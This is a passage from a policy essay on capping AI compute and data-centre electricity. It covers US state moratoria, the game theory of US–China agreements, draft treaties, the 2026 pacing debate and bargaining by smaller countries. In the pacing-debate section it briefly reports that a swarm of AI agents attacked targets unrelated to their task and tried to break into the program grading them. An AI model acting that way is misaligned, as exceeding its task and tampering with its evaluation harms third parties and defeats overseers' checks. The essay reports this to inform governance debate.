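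The floor is the least developed part. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues say that the "Right to Compute", which others have proposed, should become a "Right to Sustainable Compute", and they suggest affordable cloud platforms, open models and training programmes. They do not say how much compute anyone would have a right to.

The IEA expects data centres to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030. Shared equally among 8.5 billion people, that is about 118 kilowatt-hours each a year, roughly what a 13-watt light bulb uses if left on all year. The American and African figures below come from the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI*, and the Irish figure is based on official Irish statistics.

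| | Data-centre electricity per resident per year |
|---|---|
| Africa, 2024 | Less than 1 kWh |
| World, 2025 | About 59 kWh |
| Equal share of 1,000 TWh | 118 kWh |
| United States, 2024 | About 540 kWh |
| Ireland, 2024 | About 1,300 kWh |

To reach an equal share, the United States would have to cut its data-centre electricity use by almost 80%, while Africa could increase its use more than a hundredfold. This comparison is misleading because it counts electricity where the data centres are. Ireland uses eleven times its equal share because American companies built data centres there to serve the rest of Europe, and a Kenyan who uses ChatGPT probably relies on a data centre in another country. A fair rule would count electricity where the users are, which requires data that cloud companies do not publish.

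Whether 118 kilowatt-hours is enough depends on what people do with it. At 0.3 watt-hours per chatbot message, it would cover about 1,000 messages a day. But the same data centres stream video, store hospital records and run AI agents, which can use much more electricity than a chat.

Equal shares are only one possible rule. Grandfathering with a 10% cut would leave each American with 486 kilowatt-hours and each African with less than one, preserving almost exactly the inequality that Bakhtiarifard and colleagues object to. A compromise could reserve a floor of 30 kilowatt-hours per person, which would take 255 TWh, and auction the other 745 TWh. The revenue could pay for things like grid connections and devices, without which a share of electricity is useless in a poor country.

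### Limits that already exist

Governments have limited data centres for years, mostly for practical reasons such as crowded grids. In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators to consider whether an area was short of capacity, and whether a data centre could supply its own power, before offering it a connection. EirGrid, which runs the transmission grid, then indicated that it would connect no new data centres around Dublin until about 2028. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because existing sites kept growing into the capacity they had already contracted. In December 2025 the regulator replaced its policy, which had worked something like a local capacity cap in Dublin, with an approval rule. New data centres must now provide generation or storage on or near the site to match their demand, and must meet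 80% of their yearly use from new renewable projects in Ireland.

Singapore comes closest to deciding how much data-centre capacity is enough. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when land and power were short, and ended the pause in January 2022. Since then the government has released capacity in batches and chosen which companies receive it. It awarded about 80 MW to four bidders in 2023, announced at least 300 MW more in 2024 and opened a competition for at least 200 MW in December 2025, with strict conditions on efficiency and clean energy. Singapore controlled its own total, but a good deal of the demand moved to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, where capacity grew from about 10 MW in 2021 to hundreds of megawatts a few years later.

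In the United States, the movement spread quickly in 2026. Fifteen states introduced bills to pause approvals during the 2025–26 sessions, according to a memo by the North Dakota Legislature. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that in most states, at least one city or county had moved to pause building. The main state measures stood as follows in early December 2026.

| State | Measure | Status |
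|---|---|---|
| Maine | Pause until November 2027 on sites of 20 MW or more | Passed on 14 April, vetoed on 24 April |
| New York | Governor's pause on discretionary state environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more | In force since 14 July |
| New York | Legislature's one-year ban on all state environmental permits for sites of 20 MW or more | Passed in June, awaiting the governor's decision by the end of the year |
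| Texas | Pause on environmental permits for data centres | Began on 21 September, ended by 16 November |
| Texas | Pause on grid approvals for sites of 75 MW or more | Began on 3 August, no sign that it has ended |
| New Mexico | Governor's pause on large new sites until the state has set rules for them | Promised by the governor-elect for her first day in office |
| New Mexico | Legislature's pause on large new sites, possibly for 18 months | Lawmakers are drafting it for the session that begins in January |

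New York's order lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities, which Governor Kathy Hochul expects to take about a year, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). She had not acted on the stricter bill by late November, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). The order also affects existing plans that still need permits. One is a $19.4 billion project in Genesee County, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

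Texas shows how hard it is to tell what a limit restricts. By August, more than 1,800 projects had asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, for over 474 GW, although the state's record peak demand is a little over 90 GW. Many of those projects were speculative, and ERCOT later put only 204 of them, totalling 66.4 GW, in its top tier. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* corrects widespread reports that the state had lifted its freeze on data center approvals. Officials have resumed issuing environmental permits, but the grid remains closed to most projects, and ERCOT's findings are due on 10 December. In late August, when only the grid pause was in force, KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that it could delay about 300 large sites and would not affect many others. Some developers are building their own gas-fired power to reduce or eliminate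 their need for the grid, according to Tom's Hardware.

City and county pauses typically last six to twelve months, according to the inventory *Moratorium Nation*, to give officials time to write permanent rules. Oakland's lasts 45 days, and Charlotte's lasts 150 and exempts existing projects. Almost 40 local governments in Georgia have approved a pause, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). A few places have gone further, including Monterey Park, California, where 88% of voters approved a permanent ban.

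McGuireWoods, a law firm, reports an estimate that local bans and restrictions had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects by August 2026. That is about 9% of what four hyperscalers planned to invest in 2026 alone, and a delayed project may still go ahead or move to another county. These restrictions have probably done more to change politics than to slow the growth of compute. When four New Mexico legislators proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December the incoming governor and the chair of the state House's main budget committee supported one, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). One of the original sponsors worries that the new supporters will weaken the rules that follow.

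None of the American pauses sets a total that counts as enough. They restrict new building but let existing sites use as much power as their connections allow, and most will end once officials finish a study or write new rules.

### The case against limits

A limit on compute could deprive people of some of AI's benefits. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*). Two months later a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI also helps with ordinary research. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a survey by Google and academic partners, 637 American and British scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Around 41% also said that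 their backlog of untested ideas had grown, so some of that time has not yet turned into results.

Supporters of limits can reply that discoveries like these take very little electricity. Even if each of the 10,000 agents had kept five H100-equivalents busy for all 88 hours, they would have used less than 4 GWh, under a hundred-thousandth of what data centres use in a year. A priority rule could easily protect that work. However, the agents ran on a model that was expensive to train, and millions of customers with more ordinary questions help pay for such models. A limit that cut this income could delay the next discovery even if it never restricted mathematicians' own use of compute.

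Second, nobody knows the right total. A government that had frozen data-centre electricity at its 2018 level, about 205 TWh, would have thought that was enough, but data centres now use more than twice as much. Much of what they do today would have been impossible under that cap, and no official in 2018 could have listed those uses. But officials regularly set limits without knowing the ideal number, as they do for fishing catches and road speeds, and then adjust them. If permits were tradable, a very high price would suggest that the cap is too tight for the harm it prevents. Without a cap, the choice falls to investors, and the total is whatever they are willing to finance. Uncertainty about the right total is a good reason for the government to review a cap often, but it doesn't justify never having one.

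Many critics would rather clean up the electricity than limit the computing, and for the climate they are mostly right. Bornstein and Bedi criticise a flat electricity tax on the same grounds, because it would charge a data centre that runs on hydropower as much as one that runs on coal. But clean power takes years to build, and until there is enough of it, a data centre that buys wind power may leave other customers with gas. Clean power also doesn't help a town that is short of water or has no spare grid capacity.

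Limits can also entrench companies that are already large. If New York stops issuing permits, a company with a working data centre there owns something its competitors cannot build. Grandfathered allowances would have the same effect nationally, because the companies that had used the most compute would receive the most. A government could auction the allowances, or set some aside for newcomers. Gujral and colleagues would add antitrust measures, such as making the owners of computing infrastructure serve competitors on equal terms. Critics also point to the cost of compliance. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that companies spend up to $35,000 a year complying with the EU's AI Act, which could hurt a start-up but would hardly matter to a company building a 50 MW site.

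Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Commercial Property Executive's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* that states with moratoria may lose investment, well-paid jobs and tax revenue. This is probably true of some states, but many have also been subsidizing data centres through tax breaks. Arizona has paused new sales-tax exemptions for data centres for three years, and Hochul wants to repeal New York's. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that regulation reduced American growth by about 0.8% a year between 1980 and 2012, but that covers regulation of every kind, so it is weak evidence about the effect of capping one industry's electricity.

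Leakage, where a limit in one place moves computing to another, is the hardest problem. If a Swedish limit pushed a training run the size of Llama 3.1's to India, the run's emissions would rise about twentyfold. A limit in a country with dirty power could instead reduce emissions by moving work to a cleaner grid. While turbines and memory chips remain scarce, a project that Dublin turns away takes equipment elsewhere that someone else would have used, so the world's total computing capacity may hardly change. The limit still protects Dublin's grid, but it does little for the climate.

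A government can persuade companies to stay by giving them free allowances that grow with output, but it then gives up control of the total. Auctioning a fixed number of allowances keeps the total under control but gives companies a reason to leave. A country acting alone has to accept one of these weaknesses unless the places where its companies might go adopt similar limits.

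## Could rival states agree to limit compute?

A government that acts alone to limit compute will probably lose some of it to other countries, and may feel that it is giving its rival a lead. An agreement with the rival would ease both worries. Roughly four fifths of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and China, so a limit on those two would cover most existing AI compute. But each would gain most by breaking the agreement while the other kept it.

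### The incentive to cheat

Two rival countries deciding whether to limit compute face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that every three months each country either stays within an agreed limit or races past it. If both stay within it, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1, because both bear the cost and danger of racing without pulling ahead. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, racing earns a country more points whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point each.

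Repetition changes this, because a country that cheats today can expect its rival to race tomorrow. How much that matters depends on δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a government puts on the next period compared with the present one. Impatient leaders have a low δ, and so do leaders who think that somebody will soon win for good. If each country holds back until it sees the other cheat, and then races for ever, lasting restraint is worth

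3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3/(1 − δ)

Cheating brings 5 points once and 1 in every later period, which is worth

5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Restraint is worth at least as much if δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

This assumes the rival notices cheating within one period. If cheating goes unnoticed for m periods, the cheater collects 5 points in each, and the condition becomes δ^m ≥ 0.5.

| Time before the rival notices | m | Smallest δ that keeps the agreement |
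|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 months | 3 | 0.79 |
| 18 months | 6 | 0.89 |
| 3 years | 12 | 0.94 |

An agreement can therefore hold if each government gives the day its cheating would be discovered at least half as much weight as it gives today. Better monitoring takes the place of trust, so neither government has to believe that the other is honest.

The point values are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If leaders think victory is worth 50 points, δ must be at least 0.96 even when the rival notices at once. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" expresses such a belief. A cheater that keeps part of its lead after the rival responds also has less to lose. If that lead gives it 2 points a period instead of 1, the minimum δ rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

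A shared danger has the opposite effect. Suppose that racing by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c points, because it might produce an AI that nobody controls. The condition becomes δ ≥ (2 − c)/4. At c = 1 the threshold falls to 0.25, and at c = 2 a country gains nothing by cheating.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a fuller model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model varies the gap between the two countries, the winner's advantage, the damage from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. In one of its four outcomes, "Trust", both countries would rather pause but each fears that the other will exploit a pause. In another, "Subversion", the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. Subversion ends when the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, but not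 when its chip supply is cut.

### Counting chips

How long a country could cheat undetected depends on what the agreement limits. A few researchers can keep a better training method secret, but thousands of chips need a building, a power supply and cooling. Epoch AI could estimate the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site from satellite photographs of its cooling equipment. Chip making also depends on a few companies, as Sastry and colleagues point out, so two governments that agreed to count chips could start with those companies.

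The count would still be rough. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the compute smuggled into China differ by more than the total compute of Colossus 2.

Rented chips also complicate the count, because a Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing any. A treaty that counted chips by territory would not count these toward China's total, and one that counted them by user would need cloud companies in third countries to identify their customers.

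Even a perfect count of chips would become less informative over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Companies can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation and takes far less compute than developing the stronger model. Anyone who obtains a model's weights needs no training run at all. The New Indian Express also points out that a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

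Sastry and colleagues discuss ways to oversee how chips are used, including reports from cloud companies on large training runs, monitoring that reveals the type of work but not its content, and rules requiring several parties to approve a risky run. They disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable. The risks they list include threats to privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, and too much power for whoever runs the system. They also warn that controls encourage countries to build their own supply chains. American export controls have already had this effect in China, so the small number of suppliers that makes it feasible to count chips may not last.

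A resource limit avoids part of this difficulty. An inspector who only checks how much electricity a site uses doesn't need to know what the chips are doing, and learns few secrets by visiting.

### Draft treaties

Researchers have already drafted treaties that would cap compute. In *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems using more than an agreed amount of computation, and an agency to enforce it.

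In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, published a more detailed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under its terms, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Meta used about 38 times the banned threshold to train Llama 3.1. Owners would have to place any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars and would need about two years at full rated speed to reach 10^24 operations, so a group that hid a cluster that small would gain little.

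The MIRI draft also restricts research that would let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute. Without this rule, the compute limit would weaken every year, but the rule is also the hardest part to check because it means monitoring what researchers think about. The drafters acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. The treaty also might not reduce electricity use, because people could keep using existing AI and the number of users could keep growing.

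### The pacing debate of autumn 2026

The proposal that politicians argued about was much milder. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. He wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. The last step was to seek an understanding with China.

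According to The New Indian Express, that last step has four levels, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on SALT, the American-Soviet talks on limiting missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody has built an instrument that measures self-improvement.

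None of this is a limit on total compute. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and his company has asked the government for more energy for data centres. Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry has not decided whether it would measure models' capabilities, the allocation of compute or how companies divide resources between new and existing models.

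The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for the tools to pace development deliberately. Trump rejected the idea. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, reports that he said the only control AI needed was a strong president with a high IQ, and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Some sceptics thought the essay was self-interested because Anthropic was about to go public.

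Beijing also reacted coldly, and its foreign ministry called the essay fearmongering, according to Leicht and Singer. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times, which called the essay an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Amodei had given Beijing some grounds for suspicion by asking the United States both to slow down and to keep chips from China. If China agreed to slow down, it would be doing so while behind. Singer nevertheless thinks China's position may change once its own companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their models.

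In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed American laws that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. Amodei still wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

### Washington and Shenzhen

During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the US and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, due to meet again by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the same two agreements but uses the term AI. Neither account mentions any limits, on compute or anything else.

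Trump ruled out an agreement to limit compute as Xi left, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, although outside estimates of the lead in models range from 2 to 6.5 months. A leader who believes the lead is longer will see more to lose from a deal.

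Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both presidents wanted humans to be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives Xinhua's more general version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It builds on one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026).

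Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition in AI, in which the United States "must stay ahead". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

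Trump's tone had softened a little by then. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, though not if they were "going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also repeated that whoever wins will win. Domestic opinion may be pushing him. An October poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) found that 64% of American adults, including majorities in both parties, think AI is developing too fast.

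On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact could in principle bind the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because both belong to the G20, but its announced aims do not include a limit on compute.

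### Who would stay in second place?

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently behind. It proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development, then drop the threat in exchange for a deal that slows both countries. The threat would make refusing worse for China, and dropping it would reward China for agreeing, which Amodei's plan does not do.

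Washington is already restricting the supply of chips, its strongest tool, without offering to stop, which makes an agreement harder. China has steered its companies away from the H200 chips they could buy, so it seems willing to bear a good deal of restriction. It could also retaliate. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that Beijing controls rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones, and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. The American threat to withhold chips will also weaken as Huawei makes more of them.

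Even if both sides wanted to cap compute, they would still have to agree on each country's limit, and the obvious rules for setting those limits give very different results.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Freeze both countries where they are | The United States keeps about seven times China's compute |
| Equal totals at China's present level | The United States switches off about 86% of its compute |
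| Equal compute per person | China may have about four times the American total |
| Equal electricity | The United States gets about 2.5 times China's compute |

The last row assumes that American sites are as efficient as Colossus 2 and Chinese sites are as efficient as Horinger. Each government could call one of these rules fair and another absurd. A deal might let China add compute faster until the gap narrowed to an agreed ratio, but the United States would have to give up a lead that its leaders call essential.

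The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 settled a similar rivalry among naval powers by allowing the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. It stopped an expensive race to build battleships for more than a decade. But many Japanese officers resented their country's lower rank, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

### Arms control and climate treaties

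Governments tend to limit activities they can detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but allowed underground tests, which were much harder to detect. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons without a system of inspection, and the Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret programme. Limits on large data centres would probably be easier to verify than limits on algorithms, because data centres, like atmospheric tests, are harder to hide.

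Countries also shift their effort to whatever a treaty leaves out. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, and both sides then put more warheads on each missile. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not limit the number of cruisers, and the naval powers then built more of them. If a treaty capped the number of chips, companies would work harder on better chips and algorithms. That would defeat a limit meant for safety, but a limit on electricity could still work, because it encourages companies to do more computing per kilowatt-hour.

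Arms control can be slow, and rivals draw different lessons from it. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation in Beijing in which the writer said that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The writer's counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Trump likes the idea of limits on nuclear weapons but has shown no such interest in limits on compute. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reports that he used the September summit to call for arms control talks between the United States, Russia and China.

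Climate treaties are the closer precedent for a resource limit, and most of them are discouraging. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country, but each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, and the United States has left it twice. States could easily sign a compute agreement modeled on Paris, but it would restrain them very little.

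The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, worked far better. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and members restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined. Chip making is even more concentrated, so a similar rule could work for compute, with members selling advanced chips only to one another. The comparison fails in one respect, because refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals, whereas AI developers have no substitute for compute.

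### Is a resource limit easier to agree than a safety limit?

A resource limit is easier to check, because meters and satellite images are mostly enough, but states have less reason to want one. Data centres emit so little of the world's carbon dioxide that neither Washington nor Beijing would see much shared danger in the other building more of them, so c in the game is close to zero. China's ability to build power stations quickly is also one of its main advantages in AI, and an electricity cap would remove that advantage.

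A country that limits its own building of data centres reduces the strain on its grid and the pollution of its air, whatever its rival does. If this benefit is worth b points a period, the condition for keeping an agreement becomes δ ≥ (2 − b)/4, the same formula as for a shared danger. A country with very crowded grids might therefore keep a resource limit out of self-interest. It also has less need for a treaty, since local rules bring it most of the benefit.

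A safety limit requires more intrusive inspection but affects fewer users. Most of the world's AI compute is outside the leading developers, so a rule on the largest training runs could leave ordinary commercial use alone. The value of c could also be much larger, because a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten both countries. But governments have to believe in that danger, and so far Trump has dismissed it in public and Beijing has called Amodei's warnings fearmongering.

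A safety limit between the United States and China looks more likely, but probably only after something has frightened both. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI and interviewed arms control negotiators, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is unlikely because it would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. They expect an AI disaster with a large death toll to make the two presidents negotiate directly instead. The technology to verify such a deal does not exist yet, so they want governments to prepare it beforehand. Such a disaster has never happened, but preparing verification would make sense even if their forecast is wrong.

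### Hotlines and shared tests

Many observers think the two countries will not agree on limits and should concentrate on smaller measures. Bharath Reddy, writing in The Indian Express after the Washington summit, considers incident reporting and crisis communication the most feasible area. An AI agent that breaks into another country's systems by accident could look like a deliberate attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. He also sees room for common methods of testing models, such as agreed ways to check whether an agent can escape its testing environment. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published on 14 September, supports sharing information about risks and cooperating on evaluation. His third area, rules on who may use models with dangerous hacking skills, is harder because nobody can monitor or revoke a model whose weights are public.

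Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du make a similar case in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). They argue that the United States does not have to trust China or slow down to want cyber incidents contained before they spread through shared software and third countries. They add that companies are reluctant to report failures, because disclosure makes everyone safer but harms the company and may show attackers where it is weak. Each country would have to overcome that reluctance among its own companies before an incident channel between the two could work. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which the newsletter writer Bill drafted with an AI model, would add quarterly meetings in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland. The agenda would include nuclear command, biological risks and financial stability, but not the wider competition.

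Events in the autumn support this view. Both summits produced communication and general principles, but both governments kept competing for chips and models. Shared testing could still affect the prospects for a limit. If Chinese and American laboratories ran the same tests and found the same dangerous behaviour, each government would have its own evidence of a shared danger, which could raise c for both. That would help a limit based on safety but not one based on sufficiency, because a joint test of whether an agent can escape does not measure how much electricity is enough.

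## How could countries bargain collectively over compute and resources?

An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the world's AI compute and still leave every other country without a say. Those countries mostly rent computing from American companies, but they also supply minerals, machines, electricity and customers that those companies need. A small country can rarely change the terms by itself, but several negotiating together may do better, whether they want more compute, a better price for hosting it or a limit on how much their region hosts.

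### Who controls the compute elsewhere?

Roughly 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, 10% to China, and 18% to all other countries. Even in these other countries, the operator is often American. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects, totalling $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States, using data up to the third quarter of 2024.

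| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another foreign country | 12% | About 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The operator matters because a government can claim legal authority over its own companies abroad as well as over its territory. Under the American CLOUD Act, for example, a US provider must hand over data on a valid order even if the server is in another country. Richardson and colleagues estimate that American law could reach about 76% of the world's compute. This combines the 54% of data-centre capacity on American soil with the 48% of the remaining capacity that is operated by American companies. With the newer figures for AI chips, and leaving China out, the same calculation gives about 82% (72% plus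 56% of 18%).

These numbers are rough. The researchers found projects by asking a search tool about "sovereign compute projects" in each country, which probably missed many ordinary commercial sites, and they used money as a stand-in for computing power. Legal reach also doesn't give a country full control. An American official cannot switch off a server in Nairobi, because Kenya also has a claim and the company has to decide whose order to obey. But every AI project whose chips were identified used American designs, so a country that replaces the operator still has to deal with Washington over the hardware.

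Countries other than the two leaders hold very unequal shares of the remaining computing power. At a UN internet forum in June 2025, Fabro Steibel of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio said Brazil had 0.2% of the world's computing power, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). Brazil has about 2.6% of the world's people.

### What can they offer or withhold?

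According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, the chip supply chain has more than 50 points where a single region holds over 65% of the world market. Some of these chokepoints belong to countries with few chips of their own.

| What a country can offer or withhold | Some of the main holders | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Ore | Congo for cobalt, Chile for copper | Other mines, and buyers' stockpiles |
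| Refined minerals | China, with almost 90% of rare-earth refining | New refineries elsewhere, though these may take a decade |
| Chip-making machines, materials and chips | Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea | These countries rely on American technology and military support |
| Power, land and water | Norway, the Gulf states, Malaysia and many others | Developers can build in the next country |
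| Access to customers | The EU, India, Brazil | Companies can change their paperwork and sell the same product |

Ore alone gives countries limited leverage. China mined 69.2% of the world's rare earths in 2024, according to Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats (2026), but its larger share of refining matters more, because ore from other countries often passes through Chinese plants. Carayannis, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Workshop on the Geopolitics of Critical Minerals and the AI Supply Chain*, report that several participants at a meeting of mining and AI researchers thought poorer countries, too, gain real leverage only when they refine what they mine. A refining country could, for instance, charge more for minerals that go into weapons than for those that go into public services. Other participants doubted that this would work for AI, since the same chip can be used for both.

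A threat to withhold supplies also loses force with use. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own suppliers. Liu (2026) uses this case in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* to warn against treating every chokepoint as a weapon. The United States is preparing for such threats with a $12 billion minerals stockpile. In *US Critical Mineral Aggression Abroad Connected to Data Center Fights at Home*, Lipstein and Kneese (2026) see the stockpile as part of a grab for resources to supply data centres.

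Electricity may be the best leverage ordinary countries have at the moment. At Colossus 2, each H100-equivalent cost about $32,000. If that cost is spread evenly over five years, a six-month wait for a grid connection wastes $3,200 per unit, or about $375 million for 100 MW of chips. A company would probably avoid this waste by ordering its chips later, but it would then lose six months of sales. A quick grid connection is therefore worth far more to the company than a slightly lower electricity price, although only while power is scarce.

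Access to customers looks like a strong lever for the EU and large emerging economies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that 16 of the 20 jurisdictions studied, including the EU, had provisions in at least three of four areas of AI safety. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required companies to evaluate the models they build. The paper also cites an argument that companies can sell the same model everywhere and supply extra documents only where the law demands them. A resource rule would have the same weakness if it covered only local data centres. A rule that tied access to a country's customers to a company's worldwide electricity use would be harder to satisfy with paperwork, but the country would need a very large market to make the company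 comply.

### When does joining forces pay?

Suppose a cloud company wants sites in four neighbouring countries. Sites in any three are worth 90 to it, and sites in all four are worth 100. If each country negotiates alone, it expects the other three to sign anyway, so its sites add only 100 − 90 = 10. If the company and the country split that gain equally, the country gets 5. If the four negotiate together, the company gets nothing without a deal, so they bargain over the whole 100. An equal split then gives the countries 50, or 12.5 each.

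The equal split is only an assumption, and a rich company that can wait will probably get more than half. If the countries get 30% of whatever they bargain over, each earns 3 bargaining alone and 7.5 bargaining together, which is still two and a half times as much.

The result reverses when the countries complement one another, meaning the company badly needs all of them. Let V₄ be the value of having all four countries and V₃ the value of having any three. If each negotiation splits the gains equally, a country gets (V₄ − V₃)/2 by bargaining alone and V₄/8 in a bloc, so it does better in the bloc only if V₃ is more than three quarters of V₄.

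| Value of any three countries (all four = 100) | Each country alone | Each country in a bloc |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 75 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 30, which adds up to more than 100 | 12.5 |

In the last row the four demands total 120, so the company would walk away unless someone lowered their demand. A bloc would help everyone in that case, since it makes one demand that the company can afford. Henrik Horn and Asher Wolinsky worked out a similar result for trade unions in 1988. Workers who can replace each other gain from a single union, while workers with complementary skills may do better in separate ones.

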